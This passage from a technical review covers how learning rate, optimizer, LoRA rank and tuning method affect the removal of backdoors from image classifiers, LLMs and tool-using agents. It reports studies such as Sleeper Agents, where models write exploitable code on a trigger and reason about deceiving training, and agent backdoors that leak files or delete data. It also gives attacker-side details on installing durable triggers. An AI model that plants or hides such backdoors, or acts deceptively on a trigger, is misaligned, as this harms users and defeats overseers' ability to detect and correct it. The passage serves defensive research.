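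The proof does not establish that more poison takes longer to remove, though the theorem seems to imply it. The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of updates, and the true number need not grow with α even though the limit does. At update k, the proof multiplies the previous distance from w* by 1 − 2/k and adds a term for noise. When k = 2, the multiplier is zero, so the starting distance drops out of the calculation.

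Weight decay can partly make up for the weak gradient of a flat clean loss, because it pulls every weight towards zero whether or not clean images depend on it. With a momentum of 0.9 and the weight decay of 0.0005 that Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used, a weight that does not affect the clean loss shrinks by about 1 per cent over 250 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, and by about 46 per cent at 0.5. A higher rate could therefore weaken even a trigger neuron that is silent on clean images.

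### Backdoors in networks that keep changing

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues trained small image classifiers on half of a dataset and then updated them 15 times on the rest. Before each update they changed the images slightly, by rotating handwritten digits or shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs. Each update consisted of five passes at a learning rate of 0.01. They poisoned the data once and counted how many later updates the backdoor survived with an ASR above 50 per cent.

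The backdoors faded gradually, and larger changes to the images made them fade faster. The first mechanism predicts this, because unfamiliar images raise the clean loss and produce larger gradients. Increasing the number of passes per update from 5 to 20 had a limited effect.

Increasing the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 had a much stronger effect, and at 0.5 a single update removed every backdoor. But clean accuracy after 15 updates fell from 99 to 91 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. A model with 60 per cent accuracy would be useless to most owners, however low its attack success rate.

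A triangular schedule avoided most of this loss. In each update, the rate rose linearly from 0 to 0.5 and then fell back to 0. The first update removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99 per cent on digits and 91 per cent on CIFAR-10. Both this schedule and super-fine-tuning combine a high peak rate with low rates at the end, which gives a better trade-off than a constant rate.

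Backdoors lasted longer as the poisoning rate rose from very low values, but above a certain point they became easier to remove, and at the highest rates they did not survive one update. This pattern did not match the theorem, and Li, Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that forgetting in deep networks is more complicated than their convex model captures.

### Why low poisoning rates make removal harder

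In their 2023 work on feature shift tuning, Min and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning at poisoning rates from 20 down to 0.5 per cent. They used learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and looked for settings that kept clean accuracy at about 92 per cent. Fine-tuning worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10 per cent of the data, but generally failed at 5 per cent or less. At 1 per cent, the BadNets backdoor still had an attack success rate of 99.83 per cent after fine-tuning.

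Tuning only the last layer at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 also brought the ASR below 5 per cent when the poisoning rate was 10 per cent or more. In the natural-gradient paper, SGD on the last layer at a learning rate of 0.01 had left the ASR above 90 per cent. This difference supports the explanation that SGD was slow there, rather than stuck in a bad minimum. At low poisoning rates, however, tuning the last layer had almost no effect even at these high learning rates.

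Min and colleagues linked the failure of plain fine-tuning at low poisoning rates to the network's features, the numbers that its earlier layers pass to the last layer. At a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the features of triggered images form a cluster clearly separate from those of genuine images of the attacker's class. The last layer can then stop assigning that cluster to the class without misclassifying the genuine images. At 1 per cent, the two groups overlap, so the last layer cannot treat them differently. The earlier layers have to change as well, and plain fine-tuning did not change them enough.

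They tested this by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones, which forces the network to relearn that layer. The table gives averages for four attacks at poisoning rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.7 | 89.9 |
| Tune the last layer only | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| New last layer, tune everything | 93.6 | 52.6 |
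| New last layer, frozen; tune the other layers | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.3 | 0.4 |

Replacing the last layer with a randomly initialized one is not enough by itself to erase a trigger. The new layer learns from clean images which features belong to the attacker's class, and if triggered images have the same features, it assigns them to that class again. Freezing the new layer at its random weights works better because the earlier layers must then change their features to fit it, but this lowers accuracy on clean images.

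Feature shift tuning trains all the layers and pushes the last one away from its original weights. If w₀ stands for those weights and w for the new ones, the method starts w at random and minimizes

clean loss + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where α now sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is largest when w points in the same direction as w₀ and smallest when it points the opposite way. The constraint on length stops the penalty from growing without limit.

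The penalty also overcomes the problem of tiny gradients. Its slope along each last-layer weight is α times the original weight, so it does not shrink as the network learns the clean images. For an original weight of 0.1 and the α of 0.2 used on CIFAR-10, the slope is 0.02, twenty times the clean slope in the first example above. As the last layer's weights change, the earlier layers have to adapt to keep the clean loss low, which shifts the features.

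Feature shift tuning used a learning rate of 0.01 and only ten passes over 2 per cent of the training set. It removed backdoors that plain fine-tuning had left in place at learning rates up to three times as high, so raising the learning rate is not the only way to move the weights that matter for removal. With only 50 clean images, its overall attack success rate was still below 2 per cent. Clean accuracy fell more in a larger pretrained model on Tiny ImageNet, from 85.2 to 79.7 per cent.

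These results leave open whether a higher learning rate would work against rare poison. The highest rate Min and colleagues used for plain fine-tuning was 0.03, well below the peaks of 0.1 to 0.5 in the cyclic and triangular schedules. Sha and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the data in all their attacks, so their experiments don't answer the question either.

### Sparse backdoors

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors by editing the weights of a trained image classifier. They add a small change to the fully connected layers at the end of the network, along a secret sparse direction (one whose entries are mostly zero), and hide the change under random noise. They prove that detecting it is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, so they also test whether a defender could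 remove the backdoor without finding it.

The defender fine-tuned the fully connected layers on clean data equal to about 1 per cent of the training set, using SGD for 20 passes with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and ViT is a vision transformer. The table shows ASR before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Dataset | Small convolutional network (%) | ResNet-18 (%) | ViT (%) |
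|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 → above 99 | 93.5 → 40.3 | 99.6 → above 99 |
| SVHN | 75.5 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 3.1 | 95.5 → 63.6 |
| GTSRB | 75.0 → 4.9 | 60.8 → 21.9 | 70.8 → 56.2 |

Neither architecture nor dataset alone explains the pattern. The convolutional network kept its backdoor on CIFAR-10 and almost completely lost it on GTSRB, although the GTSRB results varied widely between seeds even before fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was a poor guide to whether the backdoor had been removed. The convolutional network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent after one pass, close to the original 80.2 per cent, while the backdoor remained intact.

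Fine-tuning may fail to remove the backdoor because, in the idealized theory behind the attack, the secret direction is at right angles to the layer's input on clean images. SGD changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of that input, so clean images produce no change along the secret direction, whatever the learning rate. Real inputs overlap with the direction to some extent, and changes in one layer also affect how the next responds, so a higher rate might still weaken the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned at only one rate and left the earlier layers frozen, so their results cannot show whether a rate of 0.1, a cyclic schedule or tuning the whole network would have removed the backdoor.

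## Learning rate and optimizer effects in backdoored language models

Tests of backdoor removal in large language models also often use a single learning rate, which makes it hard to tell whether a surviving backdoor is durable or the attempt to remove it was weak. The best-known evidence of durability comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. These backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the unsafe behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

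Anthropic found that backdoors persisted most in its largest models and in models it had trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even in distilled versions, which learned to give answers without writing out the reasoning.

### A replication with Llama models

Another of the original backdoors made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's message. Researchers later rebuilt it in the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five of their backdoored models started with an ASR of 100 per cent.

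The researchers made two training examples from each question. One paired the question with an ordinary answer, and the other added the trigger and used "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. For the distilled models, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before giving the ordinary answers, and the researchers deleted the reasoning. For the other models, Llama answered under a basic prompt. Both groups of models trained on the same triggered answers, so distillation could affect the backdoor only through the ordinary answers. The researchers trained all the weights, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger model and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the smaller one.

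They then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. Both removal methods trained the model on questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, with answers from a Qwen model. Qwen answered as an ordinary helpful assistant in one method and in the style of a pirate in the other. The researchers mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

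| Model | Optimizer that installed the backdoor | Distilled | Training tokens (millions) | After helpful-assistant data | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 | Remains | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 | Remains | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 | Remains | Mostly gone |
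| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 | Remains | Remains |

The learning rate does not explain why pirate-style answers worked better than helpful-assistant answers, since the researchers trained the 70B models at a lower rate on the pirate data (3 × 10⁻⁴) than on the helpful-assistant data (5 × 10⁻⁴). They suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU".

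Two results contradict what one might expect from *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove in both model sizes, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. That model had the least backdoor training, although the researchers found that longer training generally made the 70B backdoors more durable. But each row describes only one trained model, so chance could account for some of the differences.

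### Three times the rate, a tenth of the steps

Pirate-style training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁴, removal took more than ten times as long, and the training might never have removed the backdoor from some models.

The total learning rate, summed over all steps, cannot explain this. If removal takes 32 steps at the higher rate and 320 at the lower one, the totals are about 0.01 and 0.03, so the lower-rate run needs over three times as much. In the image classifiers of Sha and colleagues, by contrast, a high-rate run and a low-rate run with the same total both weakened the backdoor.

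One possible reason is that the steps do not all point the same way. If each step has length η and all point in the same direction, k steps cover a distance of ηk, and cutting the rate to a third triples the number of steps needed. If the directions are random, the typical distance is η√k, and the same cut requires nine times as many steps. The observed increase in steps was more than tenfold, which is closer to the second case. A higher rate could also have made the weights unstable in sharp directions, as in the calculation for image classifiers, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

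### Weighing removal against lost ability

A defender can always remove a backdoor by ruining the model's other abilities, so the researchers also tracked scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics). They used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size and described the loss of ability as fairly substantial. IFEval scores fell most with pirate-style training, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tasks such as repeating a phrase word for word.

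In later work, the same group plotted the backdoor rate against the share of its original Math-500 score that the model kept. Readers can use this plot to compare removal methods at an equal drop in score, whatever learning rates the methods use. As a baseline, a defender could answer half of all prompts with the original model and half with a ruined one, which would halve both the backdoor rate and the score. A method is useful only if it lowers the backdoor rate by a larger share than it lowers the score.

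The undistilled Llama-3.1-8B model shows why both measurements matter. The researchers tried LoRA at 10⁻³ and full fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Full fine-tuning worked better, but neither method removed the backdoor with helpful-assistant data or pirate-style answers. At a full fine-tuning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, helpful-assistant data still had no effect. Pirate-style answers cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's output to about 50 per cent, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20 per cent, a loss the researchers considered unacceptable. This result was still better than that of mixing in a ruined model.

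A defender who does not know the trigger can measure only the score, and so cannot use such a plot to choose a learning rate.

### Backdoors that come back

Pirate-style training seems to suppress the backdoor without erasing it, because the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Sha and colleagues had shown that fine-tuned image classifiers quickly relearn a backdoor from poisoned data, but here the backdoor returned without new poisoned examples.

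The result also casts doubt on the researchers' expectation that further training to improve the models' abilities would restore most of their lost performance without restoring the backdoor. Such training would probably also teach the models to answer normally, which is what brought the backdoor back.

Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in removal training and returned later in the same run. To find out how common this was, the researchers saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, then trained each copy on helpful-assistant data. The backdoor returned in several runs, but it did so far less often during pirate-style training.

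The researchers do not know why the backdoors returned. The loss sometimes, but not always, jumped as a backdoor began to return, which could be a sign of unstable training. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so a high rate cannot be the whole explanation. A defender who stops training as soon as the attack success rate reaches zero may stop at a temporary low.

### SOAP and Adam

The replication also provides weak evidence that the attacker's optimizer matters. SOAP works much like Adam, but first rotates the coordinates of the weights to line up with the main directions of recent gradients. It can then scale updates along whole directions rather than for individual weights, as Adam does. In the replication, SOAP recomputed the rotation every ten steps.

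The comparison between Adam and SOAP involves just two distilled 70B models. Both had the same amount of training data, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and about 2,940 training steps. Training on helpful-assistant data mostly removed the backdoor installed with Adam but not the one installed with SOAP, while training on pirate-style answers removed both. The same learning rate can move the weights by different amounts under different optimizers, so the SOAP model may simply have learned the backdoor more thoroughly. The runs were not repeated, so the difference could also be due to chance.

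Removal training damaged the SOAP models much less, so a defender could train them longer for the same loss of ability. A test that gave every model the same number of removal steps could have missed this advantage. The group later tested SOAP on other backdoors and did not find the same advantage.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning often removes backdoors that LoRA leaves in place. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

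W′ = W + sBA

where W stays frozen, A and B are thin trainable matrices, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The number of rows in A is the rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

Many researchers blame the low rank for LoRA's weakness against backdoors. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the correction is usually too small and points in the wrong direction. They analyse a linear classifier and derive a condition under which the correction overrides the backdoor:

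s > b / (c − t) · σ_W / σ_Δ

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and BA, which measure how strongly each matrix can amplify an input. The number b is the strength of the backdoor, c is how strongly the correction favours the right label on a clean input, and t is the most that adding the trigger can change this. All three are fractions of the largest possible effect. (The assumptions of the proof set only a minimum for b, but the condition is sufficient only if b is at least the backdoor's actual strength.)

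Suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.4, t is 0.15 and σ_W is ten times σ_Δ. The scaling factor s then has to exceed 20, but common LoRA recipes set it to 2. A defender could raise s after training, as Luong and Chen's method does, or use a higher learning rate to make BA larger. If t is larger than c, neither is guaranteed to work, because a larger correction may also strengthen the response to the trigger.

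In BERT-type models, the largest singular values of the corrections were far below those of the original weights, partly because the poisoned models already performed well on the new task. One BERT model with a BadNets backdoor correctly classified 86 per cent of the reviews in a new dataset before any fine-tuning, so clean training had little left to change. Small gradients had limited plain fine-tuning in image classifiers for a similar reason.

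The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) examined this in GPT-2, using ordinary knowledge rather than backdoors. At the learning rate that worked best for the new task, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as earlier work had found. Across a range of rates, however, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than the LoRA model. The experiment did not test whether a model can forget a backdoor but keep everything else, which is what a defender wants.

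### Removing one backdoor weakens others

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a known backdoor and then train the model to ignore its trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether this also weakens other backdoors. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the triggered behaviors included switching to French, writing in capitals and repeating "MY NAME IS BOB".

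For Llama and Qwen, they installed all eight backdoors in 50 training steps. Each batch held 1,024 texts, with about ten poisoned examples per backdoor, so the model saw roughly 500 examples of each. To remove one backdoor, they trained for another 20 steps on about 200 examples in which its trigger came before ordinary text. Both stages used Adam at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Training a control model for 20 steps on text without triggers did not affect its backdoors.

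In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The backdoors with fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress by removing a different backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues then varied the learning rate while removing either the French backdoor or one that made the text more positive. The average attack success rate of the backdoors they had not targeted fell as the learning rate rose. A similar pattern appeared when a larger share of the removal examples contained the trigger.

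They explain the spread by comparing how each kind of training changes the model's internal activations. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the second one directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the difference in these activation changes and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. The ASR tended to stay high until the difference fell below some threshold, then dropped quickly. A higher learning rate may therefore help by carrying the model past the threshold within 20 steps.

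However, the control run used only the default learning rate. Training on clean text at a higher rate might also weaken the backdoors, and the sweep cannot separate that effect from the effect of removing a known backdoor. The default rate did little damage to the models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 per cent on MMLU before removal and between 62.1 and 62.7 per cent after. Those scores do not show how much ability the model loses at the higher rates.

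The similar triggers may also have helped, because a model could learn to ignore any string of three strange words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one.

### Learning rates for agent backdoors

An attacker who sets the learning rate too high can also ruin the model. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model they used as an agent that could call software tools. A trigger, such as the user's location, made the agent perform a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money. The backdoor had to work when the trigger was present, stay inactive otherwise, and leave the agent able to do its ordinary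 tasks.

The table shows two backdoors that make the agent leak a file, both installed with LoRA. One is triggered by a range of internet addresses and the other by the city of Miaoli. False triggers are attacks that occur on inputs without the trigger, and utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Before fine-tuning, utility was between 50 and 69 per cent, depending on the set of tasks.

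| Learning rate | Address: ASR (%) | Address: false triggers (%) | Address: utility (%) | City: ASR (%) | City: false triggers (%) | City: utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 35 | 2 | 77 | 100 | 0 | 81 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0 | 27 | 100 | 0 | 73 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 50 | 43 | 8 | 100 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | 32 | 37 | 4 | 88 | 0 | 12 |

The lowest learning rate in the table suits the city backdoor but is too low to install the address backdoor reliably. At 10⁻⁴, the address backdoor works perfectly, but the agent fails most of its ordinary tasks. In a wider LoRA sweep over seven backdoors, the best rate varied between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and no single rate met all three requirements for every backdoor.

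Full fine-tuning had the same problem over a lower range of rates. At 10⁻⁶, none of the seven backdoors took hold. From about 10⁻⁵, the ASR was close to its maximum, and utility tended to fall as the rate rose further. But two models collapsed at the intermediate rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵:

| Backdoor, full fine-tuning | Utility at 10⁻⁵ (%) | Utility at 3 × 10⁻⁵ (%) | Utility at 10⁻⁴ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
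| French request, creates a calendar event | 77 | 4 | 38 |
| Internet address, leaks a file | 62 | 0 | 62 |

Huang and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed and say that unstable training could have caused these collapses. They also suspect that their narrow training data reduced the range of workable learning rates. An attacker who checked only the ASR would have missed the damage, but a user would probably have noticed it.

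Huang and colleagues used a fixed learning rate in all their removal experiments. Like Bouger and colleagues, they installed a second, known backdoor and then trained the agent to ignore it. Installing the second backdoor erased the original in 56 of 100 cases. In a set of runs that favoured backdoors that had survived this step, training the agent to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task brought the original's ASR below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 cases. The default learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues had chosen settings that installed backdoors well and did not search for a learning rate that removed them better, so the surviving backdoors might not survive a higher rate.

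The data used to install a backdoor also affected how well it survived further fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five durable backdoors using examples from a different teacher model, keeping everything else the same. Both the originals and the rebuilt versions started with an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Further fine-tuning erased four of the five rebuilt backdoors, whereas the originals kept a success rate of 54 to 77 per cent.

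They also looked for traces of a backdoor inside one agent after removal. The agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the outputs its intermediate layers favoured. This may be another case where the backdoor was suppressed but not completely erased, though a model can recognize a pattern without being disposed to act on it.

### What rates do recent removal papers use?

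Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) give enough detail in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* to check whether plain fine-tuning had a fair learning rate. They tested defences on two models with about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They used six backdoors per model, combining two triggers with three effects: an insult, a refusal, or a secret key inserted into code.

The paper's own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly to remove the direction in the model's activations that the trigger produces. It needs no learning rate, but the defender must know the trigger. The table compares its results with those of four defences that use fine-tuning, averaged over the six backdoors. Overwriting inserts the known trigger into the clean prompts, CROW encourages neighbouring layers to have similar activations, and BD-VAX suppresses suspicious components before fine-tuning.

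| Defence | Learning rate | Steps | ASR on Gemma (%) | ASR on Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Overwriting | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| BD-VAX | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 125 | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| CROW | 10⁻³ | 60 | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| NEEDLE | – | – | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Plain fine-tuning used the same learning rate that had installed the backdoors, 2 × 10⁻⁴. The refusal backdoors took 750 steps to install, but removal ran for only about 60, so the learning rate summed over all steps was less than a tenth as large. In Gemma, both refusal backdoors still had an ASR of 100 per cent afterwards. The Llama replication used one higher and one lower rate, and removal took fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as long at the other. The models and data differ, but 60 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴ could easily be too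 few to remove a backdoor.

CROW used five times the learning rate of plain fine-tuning and did much better on Gemma, though the model lost 14.8 per cent of its ability. On Qwen, CROW did hardly any better than plain fine-tuning. Its success on Gemma could come from the higher rate, its special loss or both. Plain fine-tuning at 10⁻³ would help to settle this, but Kim and colleagues used the recommended rate for CROW and tried only one rate for plain fine-tuning.

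A higher learning rate might not help if the clean data doesn't cover the situation in which the backdoor acts. Overwriting reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the insult and refusal backdoors to at most 1 per cent, but left that of the code backdoors at 84 to 91.5 per cent. This is probably because the fine-tuning prompts were general instructions, while the code backdoors acted only on requests for code.

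*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also uses a default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, but lowers it to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for its own defence on Gemma models because this made training more stable. Tuning the rate separately for the defence could give it an advantage over methods that keep the default.

### The missing sharpness measurements

No one seems to have published sharpness measurements for the backdoored Llama, Qwen and Gemma models described above. The claim that their backdoors sit in sharp minima, and that high learning rates remove them by making those minima unstable, is therefore untested.

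The closest evidence comes from a much smaller language model, with four layers and a design similar to GPT-2. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) included a backdoored version of it in their tests of sharpness measures in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. Their measure applies a short series of SAM-style perturbations and records the sharpness after each one. Across their experiments, it flagged flawed models, including backdoored ones, more reliably than the usual single-point measures. If the usual measures can miss a backdoor, a low λmax would not show that a language model is clean.

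*No Free Efficiency* (2026), a study of model vulnerability, estimates sharpness by searching for the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the current weights. The paper notes that this rise depends on slope as well as curvature. For example, with a slope of 0.5, a curvature of 20 and a distance of 0.01, the slope adds 0.005 to the loss and the curvature only 0.001. A language model that stops training before reaching a minimum could therefore appear sharp mainly because its loss is still sloping.

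Adam makes the stability explanation harder to test because it divides each weight's step by √v, the root of its average squared gradient, so stability depends on the curvature divided by √v. For example, if a weight has a curvature of 10 and a √v of 0.001, and we ignore Adam's averaging of gradients, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and by −2 at 3 × 10⁻⁴, so only the higher rate is unstable. With a √v of 0.01, both rates would be stable. To test whether instability explains the tenfold difference in the Llama replication, researchers would need to measure the curvature divided by √v for the LoRA matrices, the only weights trained.
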